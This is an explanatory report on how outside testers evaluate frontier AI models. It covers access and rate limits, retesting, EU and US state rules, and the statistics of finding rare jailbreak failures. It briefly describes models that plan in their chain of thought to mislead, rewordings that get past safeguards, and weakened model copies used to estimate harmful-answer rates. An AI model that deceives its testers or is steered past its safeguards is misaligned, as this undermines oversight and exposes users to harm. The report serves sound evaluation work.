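For work like Apollo's, the most valuable material is the chain of thought, because a model's plan to mislead may appear only there. OpenAI says it gave several organizations direct access to GPT-5's reasoning for this purpose. According to Brundage and colleagues, however, trials of this kind have tended to be brief, and some developers shared a fixed set of examples. A tester with only those examples can't ask a follow-up question and read the reasoning behind the new answer.

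The limits on access and time multiply. Suppose a tester has five days and may send 100 requests an hour. If her software runs day and night, she can send 12,000 requests. An AI agent might need 200 requests to work through one long task, so she has enough for 60 attempts, or three at each of 20 tasks. If a technical fault ruins the first 40 hours, she has only enough requests left for two attempts per task, and has little chance of telling an occasional failure from a fluke.

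Such faults are common enough that Brundage and colleagues include them in a list of practical obstacles, drawn partly from the experience of people who run these tests:

- Rate limits can be "crushingly low".
- Some faults in the developer's interface appear only after hours of running.
- Very large, slow models cause faults of their own, such as servers that give up waiting for an answer.
- Developers change how the interface works without warning, for example by adding new reasoning settings, and the tester's software then rests on false assumptions.
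- When demand is high, a provider may substitute a weaker or compressed model without telling anyone.
- An update in the middle of an evaluation can invalidate the results so far.

A tester can easily mistake some of these problems for facts about the model. If the server times out on the hardest tasks, her software may record them as failures by the model, and her report will understate the danger. She can catch this by reading the logs and repeating the affected runs, but a short testing window may not leave enough time. The paper doesn't say how often each problem occurs.

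A tester needs generous limits and no interruptions to find out what a model can do. But Brundage and colleagues point out that privileged access would undermine a test of whether the company would notice a criminal who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts. In that test, she needs to look like any other customer, so even an invited tester with privileged access may need some ordinary accounts and a safe harbour that covers them.

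### Why testers need the same version again

If testers keep access to one version of a model, even after the developer has released a newer one, a second team can repeat the first team's work. Charnock and colleagues add that this access makes it harder for developers to report only their best runs.

A retest requires access to the old version of a model as well as the new one. Suppose an attack succeeds 30% of the time in March and, after a repair, 5% of the time in June. The repair may have worked, but the tester may also have changed her software, or a new colleague may be grading the answers more strictly. She can rule out those explanations by running the attack on both versions in the same week, with the same software and graders. If the attack still succeeds 30% of the time on the old version and 5% on the new one, the new version is more resistant to it.

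Developers can unintentionally make it hard to compare results from repeated tests. OpenAI gave o3's outside testers early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, which let them start sooner. But a result from an early checkpoint is a poor baseline if nobody can use that checkpoint again. Testers also have few ways to verify that a model with the same name is unchanged, and unannounced changes can invalidate a comparison that looks sound.

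Confidentiality can also keep a later tester from seeing the baseline results. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, its confidential information includes the outputs of any version or snapshot that it has not released to the public by the proposed publication date. As worded, this would cover findings from an early checkpoint even after OpenAI had released a later version of the same model. The first tester would need OpenAI's approval to publish those findings, and without it a second team might have no baseline to compare its own results with.

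### Depth without handing over the model

Developers have good reason not to send out copies of their weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Three approaches could give testers deep access while the weights stay with the developer.

Under **structured access**, the tester works through a controlled interface and never holds the model's weights. She might ask for the activations that 500 prompts produce in one part of the model, and the developer's computer would run the prompts and return those numbers. Developers already provide this kind of access for ordinary queries and some fine-tuning, so extending it mostly means building more functions and checking who may use them. Some risk remains because a tester can infer some of a model's design from the numbers she receives.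 She can also run only the operations that the developer chose to build, and she has to trust that the interface is running the right model.

**Secure enclaves.** An enclave is a sealed area of a computer's hardware in which a program can run without the machine's operator reading or altering it. If the model and the tester's questions are both inside, the tester can't copy the model and the developer can't see the questions. Hiding the questions would be especially useful for repeated testing, because a model that has trained on them may do better the next time without being any safer. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often decline to promise that they won't train on a tester's material. OpenMined, which makes software for private data analysis, has tried enclaves with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

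In an **on-site review**, the tester works at the developer's offices or on a monitored company laptop, and cannot take copies away. Companies considering a merger do something similar when they send a "clean team" to read a rival's confidential records in a closed environment. On-site review suits documents and interviews, and needs no new technology. It is less convenient for experiments that run for days, or for a team that wants to come back every month.

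Charnock and colleagues say that enclaves and other privacy-preserving tools must probably handle large-scale computation more efficiently and become easier to operate before developers can rely on them widely. Enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. A developer could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about a computation without revealing the data behind it, but this also takes a lot of computation for large models.

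None of these tools by itself would show a tester what the developer has left out. She might examine one model thoroughly in an enclave and never learn that the company uses a more dangerous one internally. Brundage and colleagues propose tracking a company's computing power to detect undisclosed training, but they consider audits that depend on such tracking very difficult or infeasible today.

### AEF-1 and the RUSI framework

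Without common terms, developers and testers negotiate each round separately, usually in confidential contracts. Two recent efforts try to shorten that negotiation.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organizations founded in December 2025, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, testers should have enough technical access to assess whatever they are evaluating. Where relevant, they should also get the system prompt, information about training, the developer's earlier test results and known weaknesses. If customers can fine-tune a model, testers should be able to as well. This rule is sensible for deployed models, because a test of the unmodified version would miss what customers can turn it into. Charnock and colleagues object that the standard does not specify when each kind of access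 is necessary, so a developer and a tester could disagree about what is "sufficient".

The other effort starts from the developer's worries. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran three workshops in late 2025 with support from Google. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on these workshops and other consultations, which together involved 39 experts, including some from AI companies. The paper matches each kind of access with the harms it could enable, such as theft of the model, accidental leaks and stolen passwords, and rates each combination as high, medium or low risk.

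The framework rates the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous form of access, because someone could remove the model's safeguards or plant a backdoor. Ordinary queries rate among the least dangerous overall, but still high for jailbreaks. The paper describes its ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Many of its real examples, such as criminals stealing login tokens from a sales chatbot, did not involve outside evaluators. The framework is therefore a better guide to what a contract should cover than to how often testers cause harm.

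For each risk, Hurel and colleagues list protections and say whether the developer alone or both sides should be responsible for them. One of these, logging and reviewing what testers do, could hinder repeated testing. It helps detect theft, but it may also show the developer exactly which questions to prepare for. Brundage and colleagues want a testing environment in which the developer can't observe the tests. OpenAI offers a partial solution. On request, and where technically feasible, it will not retain testers' inputs and outputs.

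The second is automatic expiry of credentials. Hurel and colleagues treat access that outlasts its authorized period as a risk, since an attacker could take over a forgotten account. But a tester who reports a flaw in one month and wants to check the repair in the next may have lost her access. The contract could set a date for the retest and provide for new credentials, so that she doesn't have to negotiate for permission again.

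Researchers have begun to use the same access labels differently. Hurel and colleagues adopt the labels AL1 to AL3 but put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both at AL1. A developer could promise "AL1 access" and give a tester neither, so a contract should list what the tester will receive as well as the level.

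## When the law gives a right to test

A tester who works under a contract gets only what the developer agrees to give her, and she cannot insist on a second round. In the EU, a regulator can now order a developer to open its model for testing, and developers that sign a voluntary code promise to give outside testers access after release. Illinois, California and New York have also passed laws on advanced AI, but only Illinois requires an outside audit, which mainly checks the company's procedures.

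### The steps before an EU evaluation

The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 92*, from its online edition of the Act, sets out the office's power to test them. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it needs one of two grounds:

- It wants to know whether a developer is complying with the Act, and the information it has already requested is not enough to tell.
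- It wants to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers that come with the most capable models.

The second kind of investigation can follow, in particular, a formal warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. The office can also investigate without such a warning.

Nobody outside these bodies can demand an evaluation under Article 92. The university researcher whose test account leaked emails could send her results to the AI Office, but the article would not require the office to act on them. The company that built the email assistant on another firm's model has slightly more recourse, because the Act lets such companies lodge a formal complaint against the model's developer.

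Before it asks for access, the office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. This could help the office avoid repeating work that the developer has done well, but it also gives the developer an early idea of the office's concerns.

The Commission then adopts a decision requesting access, in which it has to give the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and state the fines for failing to provide access. The developer therefore knows that the test is coming and roughly what it is about. The Act as adopted in 2024 caps these fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for refusing.

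The office can run the tests itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to run them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets the rules for choosing experts. The Commission normally invites applications and may keep a standing list, from which it can pick experts without a new selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Both routes should make it quicker to arrange a second round of tests than the first.

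Judging whether an expert is independent may be harder. The Commission has to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, any earlier appointment to test models on its behalf, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people with the most practice at testing these models got it by working for the developers, and the regulation does not automatically exclude them. An expert who returns for a retest knows the baseline and can use the same methods, but her first appointment might cast doubt on her independence.

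A developer may object to an expert and give reasons, but it has no veto. The Commission can end an appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

### Access like an employee's

The regulation allows much deeper access than invited testers have usually had. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while a tester is using it. Access may include everything the developer's employees can reach. AL3, the deepest level Charnock and colleagues proposed, does not include handing over the weights.

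Permission to use a model is of limited use if the connection is too slow. The Commission's decision can therefore set minimum requirements for performance, including latency (the delay before an answer) and throughput (how much work the system handles in a given time). At 100 requests an hour, the tester in the earlier example needed five days to send 12,000. With a guaranteed 2,000 an hour, she would need six hours, and could lose a day to a software fault and still finish sooner than before.

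The developer must also make sure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". This could cover many of the obstacles that testers have reported, such as very low rate limits and servers that stop responding. The meaning of "materially" is open to dispute, because a cap of three attempts at each task might have little effect on a search for common failures but ruin a search for rare ones. The Commission can avoid many such disputes by putting numbers in its decision before testing starts.

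Logs of the Commission's access to a model could help the developer prepare for the next round of questions. The Commission may require the developer to switch off any logging that could track this access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Without logs, the developer is less able to detect theft. The regulation makes the experts partly responsible for security: they must have security protocols and follow them throughout their appointment.

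Some of the test material may still reach the developer later. Before the Commission fines a developer, it sends preliminary findings and gives the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing. At that stage the developer can ask to see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see more. But under the regulation, these documents can be used only in the case and related proceedings. A developer that trained a model on test questions from the file would appear to break that rule, although an outsider would have trouble detecting it.

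All these powers apply to the model, but a failure may come from another part of the product. If the email assistant leaks messages because its maker left out a filter, an evaluation of the underlying model could find nothing wrong.

### How often the Commission can come back

Neither Article 92 nor the rest of the regulation limits the number of evaluations or sets a minimum interval between them. The AI Office could test the same model in March, April and May. Each time it would need one of the two grounds, and the access would have to suit the purpose of that evaluation. These conditions should rule out testing without a reason, but they readily allow the Office to check whether a repair worked.

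Staffing is probably the tighter limit. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wrote in 2025 that the AI Office's staff were exceptional but few, and constantly faced urgent deadlines. The chairs supported enlarging its AI safety unit to 100 people. A regulator with few testers has to choose between retesting one model and testing another for the first time, even if the law allows it to do both.

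The regulation gives the Commission five years to fine a company, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct was continuous or repeated, from the day it stops. A request for access to test the model restarts the five years. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when a court is considering the Commission's decision.

Closing a case does not give the developer lasting protection either. Under Article 6(2) of the regulation, the Commission can reopen closed fining proceedings, including when:

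- the measures it asked the developer to take have proved ineffective;
- the developer has broken commitments that the Commission had made binding;
- the decision to close the case rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risks from the model have changed significantly.

Suppose the Commission closes a case after a developer improves its filters, and six months later a retest shows that simple rewording gets past them. That result would be evidence that the measure was ineffective. If the filters still worked but the developer had since connected the model to laboratory equipment, the Commission could rely on the change in risk instead. The word "including" means other reasons may also count.

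If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. One alarming test result could therefore be enough for a temporary restriction while testers run a second round to check how reliable that result is.

### When the Code of Practice calls for a new assessment

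Article 92 gives the regulator the power to test but sets no schedule. The more regular duties come from the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers models with systemic risk. The chairs drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these obligations.

Signatories assess a model before its release and send the results to the AI Office in a Model Report. After that, the amount of work required depends on what happens.

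| Event | What the developer must do | External evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches a trigger point that the developer chose, such as a date or a level of computing power | Run lighter tests, for example automated ones | Not required |
| The developer plans a material change to the model, such as access to new tools | Finish a full assessment before the change reaches the market | Required, with exemptions |
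| A serious incident, a near miss or a better test method undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | Carry out a full assessment and update the report within a reasonable time | Required, with exemptions |
| Six months have passed and the model is still among the developer's most capable | Carry out a full assessment and update the report, with exceptions | Required, with exemptions |

A better test method is an unusual trigger because it requires the developer to reconsider a model that has not changed. For example, if researchers find a much more effective way to draw out a model's knowledge of pathogens, the earlier result may have been too low.

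Exceptions and a narrow scope weaken the six-month rule. The developer can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. It can also skip the update if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one for every risk the developer has identified. The rule also covers only a developer's most capable models. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major releases are 110 days apart, so a newer model may displace an older one before the six months are up. Customers may go on using the older model for much longer, with only the other triggers for an update still applying to it.

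Developers doing a full assessment do not have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate to the model's risks. For example, a developer that gives its model a web browser might reuse last month's tests of chemistry knowledge and run new tests for cyberattacks.

However, testers also repeat old tests to learn whether the first result was reliable. For a single assessment, the code lists repeated runs and reproduction by third parties as ways to show that an evaluation is sound, and it says developers should pay for enough computing to allow re-runs. It does not require the same care months later, when a second team might want to check the first team's finding. The developer first decides which results are still good enough, and the AI Office can challenge that judgement when it reads the Model Report.

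### Outside testers under the code

In each full assessment, signatories must use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. Appendix 3.5 allows two exemptions.

The first covers "similarly safe or safer" models. To use it, a developer compares the new model with a reference model that was either on the market before the chapter appeared or has already been through a full assessment. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any change in the model or its safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

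This exemption is reasonable for small updates, since otherwise a developer would have to hire outside testers for every adjustment. Its weakness is that the developer runs the comparison itself, and an outside tester might have found a difference that makes the exemption invalid. The code calls for a wide safety margin when measurements are uncertain. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

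The second exemption applies if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. It can then go ahead without them, but must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The code does not specify how much to allow.

Measure 3.5 separately covers access after release and applies even without a new assessment. Signatories must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. This model access roughly corresponds to what Charnock and colleagues call AL1. Developers publish selection criteria and choose among applicants, and they may give fewer evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The "similarly safe or safer"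 exemption applies here too.

The access under Measure 3.5 covers the most capable model versions on the market, but signatories do not promise to keep earlier versions available for comparison. An evaluator who wants to retest a repair by running the same attack on the repaired and unrepaired models still has to negotiate access to the unrepaired one.

Measure 3.5 also contains a safe harbour. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing findings, which rules out both lawsuits and account suspensions. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure. The developer cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary,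 for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

This gives evaluators more freedom to publish than the bounty agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI, which can keep findings confidential even after the flaw is fixed. But the promise is made to independent external evaluators, in a passage about people the developer has selected for access, so a researcher who attacks safeguards from an ordinary account may not be able to rely on it. The chapter also sets out no procedure for evaluators to enforce the promise themselves.

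Signatories also agree not to train on evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. During monitoring after release, they may store and study the results to reduce systemic risk (Measure 3.5), but in a full assessment they need the evaluators' express permission to store or analyse anything from a test run (Appendix 3.5). Questions that an evaluator plans to reuse the next year are therefore better protected in a full assessment.

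### State laws that audit the company

The US state laws rely much less on direct tests of models.

| Law | What an outsider examines | How often | Who chooses the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls | Every year, from 2028 | The developer |
| California SB 813 | The risks of an AI system or model, if a company wants an assessment | No frequency set | The company, from organizations that the state has designated |
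| California AB 1405 | Controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law | No frequency set | Whoever commissions the audit, from a state register |
| New York RAISE Act | No independent audit required | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Illinois requires large developers to undergo independent audits, which neither California nor New York does. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The law also sets detailed requirements for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) reports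 that a first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million in civil penalties, and each later one as much as $3 million. For the largest companies, the EU's maximum penalty is much higher.

An auditor of this kind checks whether the company did what the law and its own controls require. A company could rightly pass even in a year when attackers repeatedly got past its safeguards. The auditor might also discover that the company never made a repair it had announced, which someone testing through an ordinary account could only suspect. A procedural audit is therefore a useful addition to repeated jailbreak tests, but a poor replacement for them.

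A developer might also release about three major models between one yearly audit and the next. Illinois partly makes up for this by requiring developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. Skadden describes this as a duty to disclose the evaluators' involvement, so a developer that used none would apparently have to say so but not have to hire any.

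The definition of deployment in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* should make early testing easier, because it excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for research or evaluation. A developer can therefore give testers access without first publishing the report that deployment requires.

California passed its two laws in September 2026, and neither requires a developer to undergo testing or an audit. One of them, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state has recognized as expert in assessing AI risks. The state has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for them. A company may pay for its own assessment at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The law expressly does not make an audit a condition for developing or operating AI.

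Earlier versions of SB 813 gave companies a stronger reason to volunteer for certification. One would have made certification a defence against liability for injury or damage, and a later one would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence in a lawsuit. This gives developers less reason to pay for repeated assessments, although stronger legal protection would also have given them a reason to look for a lenient assessor.

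The legislature also dropped a provision that would have mattered more for repeated testing. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood in June, describes advanced standards that would have covered whether a system needed continued monitoring or periodic reassessment after release. The enacted text contains no such requirement.

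From January 1, 2029, only people on a state register may carry out the audits covered by AB 1405, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not assess their own work, and former employees of the developer must wait 12 months before auditing anything for which they had material responsibility. An auditor can suggest how to fix a problem and can probably return to check the repair, but someone else must check any repair the auditor designed. Independent researchers who attack a model on their own behalf probably do not need to register, because the law applies to work done on behalf of a third party.

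AB 1405 requires an audit report to identify anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in her evidence or access. This may be the law's most useful rule for readers of audits, because a second auditor could start with that list instead of guessing what the first one missed. The law requires the auditor to give the report to the company but does not itself require publication.

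Some developers have asked for laws that require direct testing of models. The same committee analysis quotes a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory third-party tests of powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wanted the authorities to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would require developers to engage an outside evaluator "regularly", but Congress or a regulator would have to set the interval.

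Illinois has already provided for federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must list federal requirements, including those on independent audits, that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, so that companies can comply with those instead. Under California's SB 813, officials must similarly accept existing audits where practicable, if they meet the state's requirements. Companies would avoid paying twice for the same work, but the public would get one auditor's judgement instead of the two that separate rules might have produced.

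## How many attempts a challenge needs

A tester may negotiate her query budget in a contract, or the European Commission may set it in a decision. In either case, the right number of queries depends mostly on how rare a failure the test should catch, and no realistic budget is large enough to catch the rarest failures.

### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose a model fails on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. The model passes one attempt with probability 1 − p, and k attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The tester therefore sees at least one failure with probability

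1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model fails once in a thousand attempts (p = 0.001), 100 attempts will reveal at least one failure only about 9.5% of the time, and 3,000 attempts will do so about 95% of the time. A tester who stops at 100 will usually report a clean result, even though a product that receives a million such requests a day would fail on about a thousand of them.

The same reasoning shows how much a clean result proves. After n attempts without a failure, the tester looks for the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

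(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 attempts without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

The university researcher retested her email attack with twenty messages, which gives a bound of about 14% (or 15% by the rule of three, which is less exact for small samples). Her attack had worked 30% of the time before the repair, so she has fair evidence that the repair helped, but the attack might still work one time in ten.

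| Failure rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Time at 50 requests a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 35 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 10 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 42 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 114 years |

The second column gives the number of attempts a tester needs, with no failures, to show that the failure rate is no higher than the rate in the first column. A single failure in n attempts raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so showing that the rate is at most one in a million would take 4.7 million attempts instead of 3 million. If the tester's software could send only 50 requests a minute, even 3 million attempts would take longer than the EU code's 20 business days.

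The same arithmetic applies to testing other software. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that bounding a program's failure rate at one in a billion by sampling alone takes roughly three billion runs. The paper reduces that number by proving that most inputs cannot cause a failure and sampling only the rest. If a proof covered 99% of cases, 30 million runs would be enough. This method would probably help more with the simple code around a model, such as a rule that blocks emails to unknown addresses, than with the model itself.

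A test run with no failures is still useful evidence about common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how well such a run distinguishes a given failure rate from one half as high. Suppose a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. That result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it hardly helps distinguish those two rates. For failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would shift the odds between the given rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two.

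Kaur's calculation also shows why a skilled adversary can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine prompts. A hypothetical red team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in a thousand. The red team's success rates are invented, and a real team would have to measure its own on models with known weaknesses. If it broke safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure to break a model would provide no evidence about whether that model was safe.

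### Why real attempts are not independent

The attempt formula requires the number of independent attempts, which can be smaller than the number of requests a rate limit allows. Suppose a tester sends ten different prompts 30 times each and sees no failures. If each prompt either always causes a failure or never does, her 300 requests amount to ten independent attempts. The upper bound on the share of prompts that cause failures is then about 26%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent attempts would give. Real prompts usually fall between these extremes.

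Sending each prompt only once has the opposite weakness, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five fairly small models with public weights. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using the most likely word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

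Those larger shares depend heavily on the accuracy of the grader, which was another AI model. The attempt formula also applies to the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. Anyone who tests at this scale should check the flagged answers by hand.

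Wording matters at least as much as repetition. The same researchers had a model reword nearly every request in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the safeguards. For one request, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer harmfully about once in a million tries, but 19% of the time with the worst rewording. A tester who wants to know what customers will experience should therefore usually use some of her attempts on different wordings. To check a particular repair, she also needs repetitions.

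Testers also learn as they go. Suppose each attempt initially has a 0.1% chance of success, and the tester doubles that chance after every 100 attempts by improving her attack. Over 500 attempts, she has a 96% chance of at least one success, compared with 39% if she learns nothing. A test in which no randomly chosen prompt succeeds therefore sets no upper bound on what a persistent attacker could achieve.

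How much evaluators can infer from an AI agent's clean record also depends on what happens after the agent fails a step. Evaluators sometimes divide a long dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that fails ten out of ten attempts at each of four milestones. It calculates how many attempts the agent could make in real use before this record no longer guaranteed, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task was at most 1%.

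The record covers at least 169 attempts, each at a single milestone, if the agent must start over after every failure, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed. With four milestones, each with a small success probability p, the chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly Bp^4 if the agent starts over and (Bp)^4/24 if it keeps its progress. The chance therefore rises much faster with B when progress is kept, so a report on an agent should state whether the product saves partial work.

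Both figures hold only if the success rates measured in the test are at least as high as those in real use at every stage, whatever happened in earlier stages. A hidden common cause can break this condition. Suppose an agent gets past each of two steps exactly when a certain server is misconfigured, as it is in 10% of networks. Separate tests on fresh networks give each step a 10% success rate, and multiplying the two gives 1%. But an agent that gets past the first step has found a misconfigured server and will get past the second as well, so the true chance of passing both is 10%.

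### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Testers who can't make millions of attempts can try to extrapolate from a smaller number. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models.

The forecasting method starts from each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that the prompt draws out a harmful answer. A prompt that has produced only refusals may still have a probability of one in ten thousand, which a pass/fail result would not show. The forecaster ranks the prompts by this probability and looks at how fast the highest values rise as the sample of prompts grows.

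Suppose the worst prompt in a typical hundred works one time in a million (10^−6), and the worst in a thousand works one time in ten thousand (10^−4). Testing ten times as many prompts has multiplied the exponent by two thirds, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that, for the most dangerous prompts, this factor stays roughly constant with each further tenfold increase. The next exponents would be about 2.7 and 1.8, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should work about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale and extend it.

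To test the method on misuse, the researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a helpful-only model write 100,000 prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results on 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they forecast misuse risk at 90,000 prompts from 900. That margin is wide, since with a forecast of 1% the true value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, but it may be enough for a developer to see that a failure will probably appear soon after release. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

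In most of these tests, the researchers used the model's word probabilities to measure the probability of one particular harmful sentence. An outside tester would need AL2 access to do the same. With only the public product, she would have to sample repeatedly. Collecting 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts would take about 33 hours at 50 requests a minute, which is slow but feasible. In a smaller experiment that used repeated sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would work in more than half of attempts.

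From the individual probabilities, Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt runs once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the attempt formula with a different p for every prompt. They found that the total probability can be high even when no single prompt is reliable.

They assumed that real users send the same kinds of prompts as the evaluation contains and that attackers don't adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later showed how much this matters in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied the method to real prompts, labelled "toxic", that users had sent to a chatbot, and measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

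The forecast is too low when the worst results come from a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation didn't include, and an attacker will look for such prompts. It can also be too low if the riskiest prompts get worse faster than the fitted line, even when the evaluation includes them. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecasts become accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. This requires the ability to train the model, so an ordinary outside tester would still have to work with the model as it is.

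Angell and colleagues improved a different part of the method, the estimate for each prompt. They made a copy of the model less safe, collected its harmful answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, and 500 were enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000. However, the tester needs the model's weights. Their forecasts for new prompts were also accurate, but rewordings of the same request could appear in both the evaluation set and the set they were predicting, which made the task easier than forecasting unfamiliar requests.

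### What a larger token budget reveals

One attempt by an AI agent can involve hundreds of steps, so evaluators often measure budgets in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test on UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the score at that budget was a lower bound on what the models could do.

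UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the same pattern in other work. In its collection of shorter cybersecurity tasks, models solved about 8% only after the budget reached 10 million tokens. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

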